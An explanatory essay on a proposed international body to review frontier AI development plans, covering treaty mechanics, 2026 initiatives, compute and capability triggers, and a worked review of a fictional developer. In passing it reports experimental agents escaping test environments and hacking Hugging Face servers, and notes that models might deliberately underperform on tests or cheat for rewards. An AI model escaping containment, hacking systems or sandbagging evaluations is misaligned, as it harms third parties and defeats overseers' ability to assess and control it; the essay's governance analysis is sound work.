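# An International Body to Review Frontier AI Development Plans: Advisory and Binding Powers, and How One Could Grow into the Other

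## What is being proposed, and who has proposed it?

An international review body for frontier AI is a proposed organisation that would examine what the leading AI developers intend to build, before and while they build it. No such body exists as of December 2026. Governments, scientists and some of these developers have asked for something similar, but they differ widely on how much information it should have access to and whether its decisions would be binding.

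*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those being trained to surpass them. Unlike software that only reads X-rays, a general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, answering questions about chemistry and operating other programs. Which systems qualify as frontier AI changes as the technology improves, so a body that reviewed them would have to keep updating its remit. Developers train such a system by running very large quantities of text, images and code through it on many thousands of specialised chips and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. They then test it and deploy it to customers or their own staff.

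A *development plan* is a developer's account of what it intends to train, what computing power and safeguards it would use, and when it would stop. Presumably every large developer already writes most of this down, since such expensive projects need a schedule. Under the proposal, an international body would review these plans.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from older industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require offshore operators to give a regulator a written argument that their installations were safe. For an AI system, the claim might be that a chatbot cannot help an amateur make a pathogen. The evidence would be test results, and the argument would explain why those tests are hard enough to establish the claim.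 A development plan can be written before there is a system, or even a detailed design, for a safety case to cover.

A review body's findings could take two legal forms. A *recommendation* is a finding that its addressee has no legal duty to follow. If a surveyor tells a house buyer that the roof needs replacing, the buyer may still move in without replacing it. A *binding decision* is a finding that its addressee has a legal duty to carry out, whether or not anyone can enforce it. If the town's building inspector orders a halt to work on an unsafe extension, the builder must stop, even if no inspector will check. A state can defy a binding decision and face no consequences, while a recommendation can still harm its addressee, for example if a mortgage lender reads the survey and refuses the loan.

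### How a treaty reaches a company

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states take on treaty duties in steps. Negotiators agree on a text, and governments sign it. For most major treaties, signing only obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state formally consents later by ratifying the treaty, normally after a vote at home. In the United States, that vote requires two thirds of the Senate. The treaty still takes effect only when it meets a condition set by its drafters, usually a minimum number of ratifications. A badly chosen condition can delay a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it and several, including the United States, have not.

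A treaty creates duties between states, and a developer has none under it until national law imposes them. States usually do this through legislation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to apply its prohibitions to people and firms on its territory, and Congress passed a law for that purpose in 1998. In a few countries, such as the Netherlands, courts can apply some treaty provisions directly because the national constitution allows it. A binding decision about a laboratory in San Francisco would therefore go from the review body to the US government, which would apply it to the company under an American statute. If the United States had not joined the treaty, the decision would have no legal effect on the laboratory.

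### From an atomic agency to a forum

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They suggested that companies could first adopt parts of this regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it. Within weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

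The analogy with the IAEA is looser than it sounds, because IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material, while national regulators license reactors. An authority that could restrict the deployment of an AI system would have more power over developers than the IAEA has over the operators of power stations.

Proposals made since 2023 have varied in strength. In September 2025 more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. They did not list the red lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out, and no such agreement is in force. Some researchers have gone further and drafted treaties under which an international body could stop development outright. Altman now uses softer language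 than he did in 2023. At the summit of the G7 group of wealthy democracies in June 2026, he said that countries need an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to SecurityWeek. A forum has no inspectors, unlike the authority in the 2023 essay, but one phrase from a summit is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

### What already exists

Several governments have set up *national institutes*, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI. The United Kingdom founded one of the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its staff test models, sometimes before release, for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and publish some of their findings. The institute depends on developers to provide the models and on other governments to allow it. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported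 that on 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American laboratories from giving the institute early access. While the block lasted, the institute had no legal power to demand that access.

Nine countries and the European Union linked their institutes and equivalent offices in a network in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network has no authority over them or over companies.

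The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and write a yearly summary, which under the Assembly's resolution must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The nearest model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists also assess evidence and leave decisions to governments. The AI panel held its second meeting alongside a summit in Barbados in November, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). A separate group, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produces the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel, which gives technical feedback and endorses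 no particular policy.

None of these bodies can approve or stop a project. The European Commission, whose AI Office takes part in the network, comes closest. Under the EU's AI Act, it can restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market or have the model withdrawn, but a developer elsewhere could keep training it. CNA reported in October that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, nevertheless considers the Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Even governments that favour regulation therefore disagree about whether another institution is needed.

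### Four initiatives in one autumn

Security failures in the summer of 2026 gave the idea new urgency. In July, experimental OpenAI agents, part of a swarm of some 1,200, broke out of their test environments and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that makes machine-learning tools. Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported autonomous hacking incidents too, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. In Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017.

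Norway and Finland acted first. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, had the support of 20 states and the European Commission at its launch. The states were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list of signatories has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. France, Britain, Japan, the United States and China were not among the supporters at the launch. Head Topics reported that, just before the November summit in Barbados, Gill put the total at 32 states and the Commission.

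The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. Their request to UN member states bears most directly on a review body. They ask these states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

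This is the most explicit governmental request for a new institution among the four, but it is still only a request to explore. The signatories did not specify thresholds, who would measure them, or what states would do once convened. Verification also requires a commitment that can be checked, and the text contains none. The demand for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their rivals. Testing before deployment would in any case come after training, when most of the money has been spent and the system already exists.

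The political reception was mixed. In the same week, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had recently spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When reporters asked his AI minister whether Canada was leading these efforts, the minister pointed to domestic legislation.

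Scientists followed on 13 October with an open letter on *cyber-capable* AI, meaning models that can carry out cyberattacks. CNA reported around 400 signatories that day and dpa-AFX reported 463; both said they came from 34 countries. The signatories include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known researchers. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.

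The signatories want organisations that build or test such models to keep them air-gapped by default, meaning on computers with no connection to outside networks. An international body would standardise good practice for safer ways of granting internet access. Developers would have to report containment failures to the body, which would record them and eventually make them public. The passages that dpa-AFX quotes give the body no power to punish or forbid, although dpa-AFX calls it a "regulatory body".

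The two camps are closer on LeCun's point than the headlines suggest. The letter describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's report *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If ordinary carelessness caused some of them, an incident register is a sensible remedy, because it works much like accident reporting in aviation. It would provide less information about a training run that has not yet gone wrong. The signatories also consider voluntary commitments inadequate, but their recommendations do not specify which law would compel a developer to report, who would found the body or who would pay for it.

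France assembled a different coalition. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting, partly by video, at which governments and companies signed the same text. It was published under several titles, including the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The text has no ratification procedure and creates no treaty duties, and the Dutch government files it under diplomatic statements.

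Counting its signatories takes some care. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish report that relays the Canadian announcement, lists these signatories at the launch:

- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
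- four civil society organisations: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an initial endorser. Japan's prime minister attended, along with the leaders of Britain and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Global News most likely mistook attendance for signature, though Japan may have joined within hours. Later counts are higher. Gill spoke of 17 states and 10 developers shortly before the Barbados summit. At the summit, Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. These figures need not conflict, because Gill counted states while Macron counted leaders, and one state can have two leaders. The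 United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at the launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

The Paris Call is the most detailed of the four on independent evaluation. According to ABC Color, governments, developers and researchers promise to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, drawing on existing mechanisms and the NAAIMES network. Evaluators would focus on malicious use, especially in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on scenarios in which people lose control of a system. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared public repository. Developers promise to disclose known capabilities, limitations and risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems, strengthen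 internal oversight and build in ways to interrupt a system's operation. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

The passage on an institution is much less detailed. The signatories will study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation, but they have not decided what it would do or to whom. Nor have they decided who may order an interruption. The reported commitments oblige developers to install an off switch but give nobody outside the company a right to use it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée's communiqué contains neither a timetable nor sanctions.

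Critics raised this immediately. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call has no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". Macron responded two weeks later that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets. If governments wrote that requirement into their laws, the voluntary text would gain force in their territories without a treaty, but none of the reported commitments obliges them to do so.

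The Bridgetown call is the least detailed of the four texts, though it addresses the widest audience. Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, co-hosted a summit on AI safety in the Barbadian capital on 23 November. At its close, Guterres called on UN member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", dpa-AFX reported. Unlike the other three texts, the call has no reported list of signatories. The organisers had planned the summit without a negotiated outcome and had excluded military uses of AI. Guterres wanted the framework to rest on "credible, independent oversight mechanisms", according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), but who would oversee whom was not settled.

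Gill said before the summit that the proposed framework would give countries a structure for building their own national safety infrastructure, and that it is neither a treaty nor a regulation. That rules it out as a first draft of a review body. He cited World Bank figures under which high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. The framework emphasizes national capacity because a government without such a team gains little from an international finding that a model is dangerous. But it would change little for the handful of developers at the frontier. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get the talks started.

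### What the body may see, and what its findings can do

None of the four initiatives would require a developer to submit a development plan before training begins. The scientists want reports of failures, which come after the event. The Paris signatories want evaluators to examine models, which they can do only once a model exists. The Call for Control would have states convene when capabilities cross a threshold, which could happen during training, but only if somebody is measuring capabilities at that point. Reviewing plans goes further than any of these proposals, so its supporters cannot simply cite these texts as endorsements.

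Anyone designing a review body therefore still has two choices to make. The first is whether it may examine incident reports, finished models, or plans and the training runs that follow from them. The second is how much force its findings have, from a recommendation that a developer may ignore to a decision that a state must carry out. These choices are independent. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel witnesses and take wreckage apart but can only recommend changes to airlines and regulators, whereas a customs officer who may see only a form can still turn a shipment away. An AI review body could resemble either of them, or could begin as one and acquire the powers of the other.

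## What would the body review, and at what point in development?

A development plan helps a reviewer only if it contains statements that could turn out to be wrong, such as "We will stop if the system can take over a test network without help." Somebody can later check whether the developer stopped, whereas "We will train responsibly" is too vague to check.

No international agreement specifies what a development plan must contain, but researchers have listed some of the contents. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects a filing before a large training run to cover the capabilities and risks the developer foresees, its information security and its planned tests. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would have firms describe their training procedures, data and hardware to a national regulator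 in advance. A full plan would also need to cover the conditions for stopping and the developer's own use of the system before its release to customers, which neither list includes.

### What a reviewer could learn from each part

| Part of the plan | What the developer would state | What a reviewer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Intended capabilities | Tasks the system should manage, with forecast test scores | Which dangers to look for and, later, how well the developer predicts its own systems |
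| Computing power | Number, type and location of chips; length of the run | Whether the project is large enough to need review, and whether its stated size fits the hardware |
| Training method | Sources of data; behaviour that the training rewards | Whether the system will study hazardous material, or could earn rewards by cheating |
| Security | Who can copy the system; which attackers the defences should keep out | Whether a thief could take the system before anyone has assessed it |
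| Containment | Networks and tools within the system's reach during training and testing | How far a misbehaving system could get |
| Tests | What testers will measure, when, and who they are | Whether a dangerous ability would show up while there is still time to act |
| Conditions for stopping | A result or event, and the person who must then halt the run | Whether the developer has promised anything that it could break |
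| Planned internal use | Which staff and automated processes will use the system, for what, and from when | Whether the system will do important work before outsiders have tested it |

The entry for computing power is the easiest to check by arithmetic. Engineers measure a training run in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that capacity in use, times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a plan lists 200,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days. That comes to about 7 × 10²⁶. If the same plan puts the run at 3 × 10²⁶, the reviewer should ask what the rest of the capacity is for.

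A reviewer can learn more from some entries by reading them together. In a 2024 paper, Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. Level three would probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but Belfield says no company was meeting it at the time. A plan would be alarming if it forecast a system able to sabotage power grids but promised only level-two security, even if both entries were accurate.

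The forecast of capabilities deserves the least trust. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper from the United Nations University, warn that new abilities can appear suddenly as systems grow, and that developers often miss them. Their example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that outside researchers adapted months after its release to produce music by turning sounds into pictures. A forecast is still useful, even when it is wrong. If a developer predicted 20 per cent on a hacking test and the half-trained system scores 60, the rest of its plan probably needs another look.

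All of these entries are the developer's own claims. Whether an international body could check them without exposing trade secrets is a separate problem.

### Before training, during it, before internal use or before release

Before training begins, a reviewer can still change almost everything about a project but has no system to examine. Some scientists want the hardest test at this point. At the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, Bengio called on developers to demonstrate that their approach is safe before they train and deploy a system. Russell added that developers who cannot do this should not build the system, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

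Taken literally, that standard might stop every frontier project, since nobody can yet predict a new system's abilities with confidence. Belfield suggests a more gradual route. Developers would at first only notify their government of a planned run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case, and eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. At this stage, a reviewer can judge the quality of the preparations. Problems such as weak security or a missing stopping condition can be found in the written plan and are easy to fix before the run starts.

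Two leading developers have proposed rules that would apply this early. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The same day, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. Both companies would gain from rules that also slow their rivals. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own training in September as a reason for common standards.

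During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished system, known as *checkpoints*. Testers can examine a checkpoint while training continues, so a review at this stage need not delay the developer. Belfield favours such tests because they can reveal threats earlier. A high score on a dangerous task halfway through training is strong evidence of a problem, but a low score is weak reassurance, because some abilities appear only late in training or after a further stage in which the system learns to use tools.

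A review before release has the most evidence, and the Call for Control asks for testing at this point. By then, though, the system may have been in use inside the company for months. A thief can copy it as soon as it exists. It can also cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If the developer's engineers use it to write the code for its successor, a flaw may pass into the next system before any outsider has seen the current one. A company could also keep its best system for its own research and never release it, and then a review at release would never take place.

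Current oversight largely misses this period. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), external assurance mostly leaves out the risks of internal use before deployment. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks and to report the results to their board or an equivalent body, but it places no direct obligations on an outside assessor. A company's own employees would therefore usually be the first to learn of a problem there.

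Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to help develop a more advanced one. If reviewers used that time for their review, the wait would be a *standstill*, a fixed period in which a project may not proceed while it is under review.

If a new body could review each project only twice, the best times would probably be before training and before internal use. Before training, reviewers can correct the plan easily, and before internal use, they can examine the actual system before anybody relies on it. National institutes already do some of the testing before release. Internal use is hard to define because researchers handle a new system from its first day. One workable definition is that it begins when someone first uses the system for a purpose other than training or testing it.

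The body might need to review only five to 20 plans a year. Belfield, writing in 2024, expects oversight to concern five to ten of the biggest companies, each with one or two frontier runs a year. The number of plans would be higher if developers start large runs more often than he assumed.

### Triggers based on computing power

A *trigger* is the event, date or measurement that starts a review. Most proposals use the amount of computation in a training run, because a developer knows roughly how much a run will need before it begins. By contrast, Belfield points out that governments often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained, or even released. A threshold in FLOP (floating-point operations) also exempts small developers from the paperwork.

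The suggested compute thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example in 2023. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* used 10²⁵, as does the EU's AI Act, and Belfield uses 10²⁶. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so it would have crossed all but the highest threshold.

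Any fixed threshold becomes outdated for two reasons. First, developers keep building bigger systems. Belfield considers a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations possible by 2030, some 2,000 times his threshold of 10²⁶. Long before then, routine commercial projects could exceed the threshold and give the reviewers more cases than they can handle. Second, better algorithms achieve the same results with less computation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall presumably reflects cheaper chips, which do not change the number of operations. But even if better algorithms account for only a factor of three every two years, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in four years, and would fall below the threshold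 while being just as dangerous.

The proposed remedies differ on whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. The Centre for Future Generations would raise its threshold whenever models above it turn out to be safe, so that reviewers keep looking at systems with unknown abilities. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for a procedure to lower thresholds as algorithms improve. Raising the threshold makes sense for a body that studies the frontier, but a treaty that tries to keep a known dangerous ability rare has reason to lower it. A review body that follows the frontier would need a separate rule for smaller systems that catch up later.

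Developers could also deliberately stay under a threshold. They might divide a run among several data centres, which is partly why Trager and colleagues want data centres to report customers who train frontier models. They might improve an existing system in many small steps, none of which counts as a large run. Or they might train a small system on a large one's answers, which gives the small system some of the same abilities for a fraction of the computation. Rules that add up all the computation behind a system, including earlier versions and the systems it learned from, would close some of these gaps but require much more record-keeping.

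### Triggers based on measured capability

A trigger based on capability would be more direct, since capability is what reviewers care about. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be about to cross a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while those above would face much stricter requirements.

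Such a trigger cannot start a review before training, because there is nothing to measure. It also depends on the quality of the tests. If testers give a system little time or no tools, it will score low, which may suit a developer that wants to avoid a review. A developer could also train a system to fail particular questions, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise a test and underperform without being trained to. Hausenloy and Dennis consider current evaluation techniques primitive and add that testing cannot prove a model safe. Even with a good test, once every leading system answers nearly all the questions correctly, reviewers can no longer tell from the scores which system is more capable.

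OpenAI's November proposal partly addresses these problems. According to Anews, the company suggested using *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower values are better. If a model assigned probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the pieces that actually came next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

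Perplexity has no top score that every system soon reaches, and developers can calculate it throughout training with little computation. But values are comparable only if every developer uses the same text and counts its pieces the same way, and a model that has already seen the text will look better than it is. A more serious problem is that much of a modern system's skill at programming or hacking comes from later training on tasks, which can leave perplexity unchanged or make it worse. The body could therefore use perplexity to trigger a review of the early part of a training run, but perplexity would be a poor guide to the later part.

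The two kinds of trigger work best in sequence. Planned computing power can start a review before training, and test results can start another once a checkpoint exists. Serious incidents are a useful third trigger. Global News reported that the Paris signatories have committed to early warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". An incident at one developer could prompt the body to review again the plans of other developers with similar containment.

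### The developer's plan or the state's regulatory system

Hausenloy and Dennis come closest to proposing that an international body review individual developers' plans. One of their eight recommendations to a UN advisory body is to "submit companies' plans for AI safety and alignment to international scrutiny". They want oversight to start at the research stage, because tests after development come too late to prevent some risks. They also think that a UN body should concentrate on building norms, since it lacks the expertise to regulate. They cite a count in which only 2 per cent of UN agendas between 1980 and 2015 concerned science and technology. But reviewing technical plans requires the expertise they say the UN lacks, so the reviewers would have to come from national institutes, universities or the industry.

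Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would examine states. It would first agree on standards with national regulators. Each state would then pass laws requiring licences for large models, the firms that train them and the data centres they use. The organisation would check whether the laws meet the standards and whether the state can enforce them, and certify the state if so. Other states could refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries advanced chips. A developer would submit its plan to its national regulator, and the international body might never read it.

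The model comes from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments and leaves them to inspect airlines. Certifying national regulators, rather than reading plans directly, keeps technical secrets in the country that already has them and lets a national regulator react quickly when a firm breaks the rules. It also helps weak regulators improve. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to train officials there.

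For frontier AI, weak regulators are probably the smaller problem. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, whose governments could regulate them competently if they chose to. If one of these governments had a certificate and then approved a reckless project, the international body could object only by threatening the whole country's certificate, a step so drastic that other states would hesitate to support it. A finding about a single plan could be much more proportionate.

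Under the IDAIS statement, developers would instead have to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. An international body would bring those authorities together, help to audit their regulations and make sure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures, including model registration and *tripwires* (agreed warning signs that call for a response). For models above the early-warning thresholds, states could require independent experts to approve a safety case "prior to further training or deployment". This wording would allow a halt in the middle of a training run. Elsewhere, the statement calls for a safety case only before deployment, so some signatories may not have had the stronger requirement in mind.

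In 2023 Ho and colleagues sorted the possible international institutions into four models:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would establish what scientists agree on;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would give more countries access to advanced systems;
- an AI Safety Project, which would carry out technical research.

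A body that reviews development plans does not fit neatly into any of them. It would need the commission's scientific independence and some of the governance organisation's access to information. Ho and colleagues describe a range of access: developers or states could report their own compliance, the organisation could audit national regulators, or it could inspect data centres. They expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Reading a developer's submitted plan is near the less intrusive end of this range.

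The body could also combine reviewing plans with reviewing regulators. Belfield, whose proposed agency would monitor individual projects, calls the difference between the two approaches a spectrum. Trager and colleagues would let their organisation monitor firms directly if a state asked it to, mainly to help countries that cannot afford their own agency. A body that certifies regulators could also read a sample of the plans they have approved. It would learn far more about a regulator from those plans than from the text of a statute, and would expose fewer trade secrets than if it reviewed every plan.

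### A narrow or a broad mandate

The questions a review body can ask depend on which harms it may consider. One of the narrowest definitions of those harms is in a draft bill that Anthropic has proposed to the US Congress. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A review body could use the same list of dangers but not the requirement that they be imminent, because a system that is still being planned cannot pose an imminent risk.

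IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* argues for a much broader mandate. It criticises a UN Security Council meeting on AI for leaving out the technology's effects on work, inequality, young people's mental health and violence against women online. These harms are already happening, and the essay argues they can be as serious as losing control of an AI system.

A development plan contains little information about most of AI's social harms. A reviewer can tell from a plan that a system will study virology and that its security is weak, but can learn almost nothing about wages in call centres, which depend on the products that other companies build and on the labour laws where they sell them. Discrimination is a partial exception, since the choice of training data contributes to it. A body with a broad mandate would therefore do most of its useful work around and after release.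 It would have less time for the earlier stages, which only a narrow body is likely to concentrate on. Ho and colleagues also advise a governance organisation to focus on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, though they concede that the boundary is hard to draw.

Some proposals would also have the body promote AI. The IAEA's statute requires it both to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose. Belfield proposes the same combination for AI, with an agency that would help countries acquire skills and computing infrastructure. That help would give states without frontier developers a concrete reason to join, which a body concerned only with safety might struggle to offer.

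Having the same body review plans and distribute access would also create a conflict of interest. If it had promised 40 countries access to a new system whose plan it was still reviewing, every week of delay would hold up its own programme and annoy the governments that vote on its budget. The United States had this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. Ho and colleagues assign access and standards to separate institutions, though they suggest that a country might have to accept the safety rules to get access. That arrangement keeps most of the incentive to accept the rules without making the reviewers responsible for distribution.

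### Military projects

Most of these designs leave military AI out. Trager and colleagues cover only civilian systems, because they expect the serious risks to arise there first and because private companies do most frontier development. They consider military arms control desirable but slower, and hope civilian rules will serve as a testing ground for it. Ho and colleagues note that states may refuse inspections that could reveal secrets to an adversary.

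The exclusion is hard to apply because Trager and colleagues give two tests for what counts as civilian AI. They define it as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence, but they also say that the distinction rests on how the technology is applied. These tests lead to different results when a company trains a general-purpose system for the public and a defence ministry later adapts it. The company's plan remains open to review under the first test, but part of the project might be exempt under the second.

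For a review before training, origin is the more practical test, because nobody yet knows all the ways the model will be used. But a government could still avoid review by taking formal charge of a training run and declaring it military. If governments took over the largest projects, a civilian body would have little left to review. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring states to declare that an exempt project exists and how much computing power it uses, without revealing its purpose, though no state has agreed to anything like this.

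### One plan from submission to final finding

The following example of a review uses a fictional developer, Quillon, and illustrative numbers. The body's trigger for review is 10²⁶ operations, and the developer may not start training until 42 days after the body receives a complete plan.

On day 0, Quillon sends its plan to its national regulator, which forwards it to the body. The company wants to use 200,000 chips for 100 days and estimates that the run will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It expects the system to complete software projects that take a skilled engineer two weeks. Testers will examine checkpoints on days 20 and 40 of the run. Quillon's engineers will start using the system on day 60, and the company will stop the run "if dangerous capabilities emerge".

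The body's staff spend three days checking that the plan is complete, without judging its quality. They send it back because it does not say who can halt the run. On day 5, Quillon specifies that its head of security and a deputy can do so, and the standstill begins. Developers have a reason to submit complete plans because the standstill does not begin until they do.

Five reviewers send their questions on day 12. They have calculated that the chips could perform 7 × 10²⁶ operations and ask why this exceeds the 3 × 10²⁶ in the plan. They also ask which capabilities Quillon would consider dangerous.

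Quillon's answer on day 19 is the most useful document in the review. It shows that the smaller figure covers only the first stage of training, which ends around day 43 of the run. For the remaining 57 days, the system will practise programming tasks and be rewarded for solving them. Both tests fall within the first stage, and none is scheduled for the second, which is the stage most likely to teach the system to hack. Quillon's engineers would start using the system midway through that stage.

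The reviewers send a draft finding to Quillon and its regulator on day 28. They recommend a further test on day 60, before any internal use, and no internet connection during the second stage. They also propose replacing the vague stopping condition with a requirement that Quillon halt the run if the system breaks into more than two of ten mock company networks.

Quillon replies on day 35. It accepts the extra test and the isolation but objects to the proposed limit, because its current system, which customers already use, breaks into three of the ten. The limit would probably stop the run at the first test without revealing any new danger. Quillon suggests a limit of five.

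In the final finding, on day 44, the reviewers accept a limit of five and ask Quillon to report any result above three within two days. One reviewer records her disagreement because that limit allows the new system to be considerably better at hacking than the current one. The body publishes a summary without the details of the test. The standstill ends on day 47. If the finding is only a recommendation, Quillon may then start training on its original terms. If it is binding, the national regulator must hold the company to the new terms.

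At $2 per chip per hour, 200,000 idle chips would cost Quillon about $400 million over the 42 days. The real cost would be lower if the company used the chips for other work or submitted its plan while the data centre was still under construction. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At least one developer has therefore accepted a delay of this length voluntarily, although companies may resent a compulsory one before every large run.

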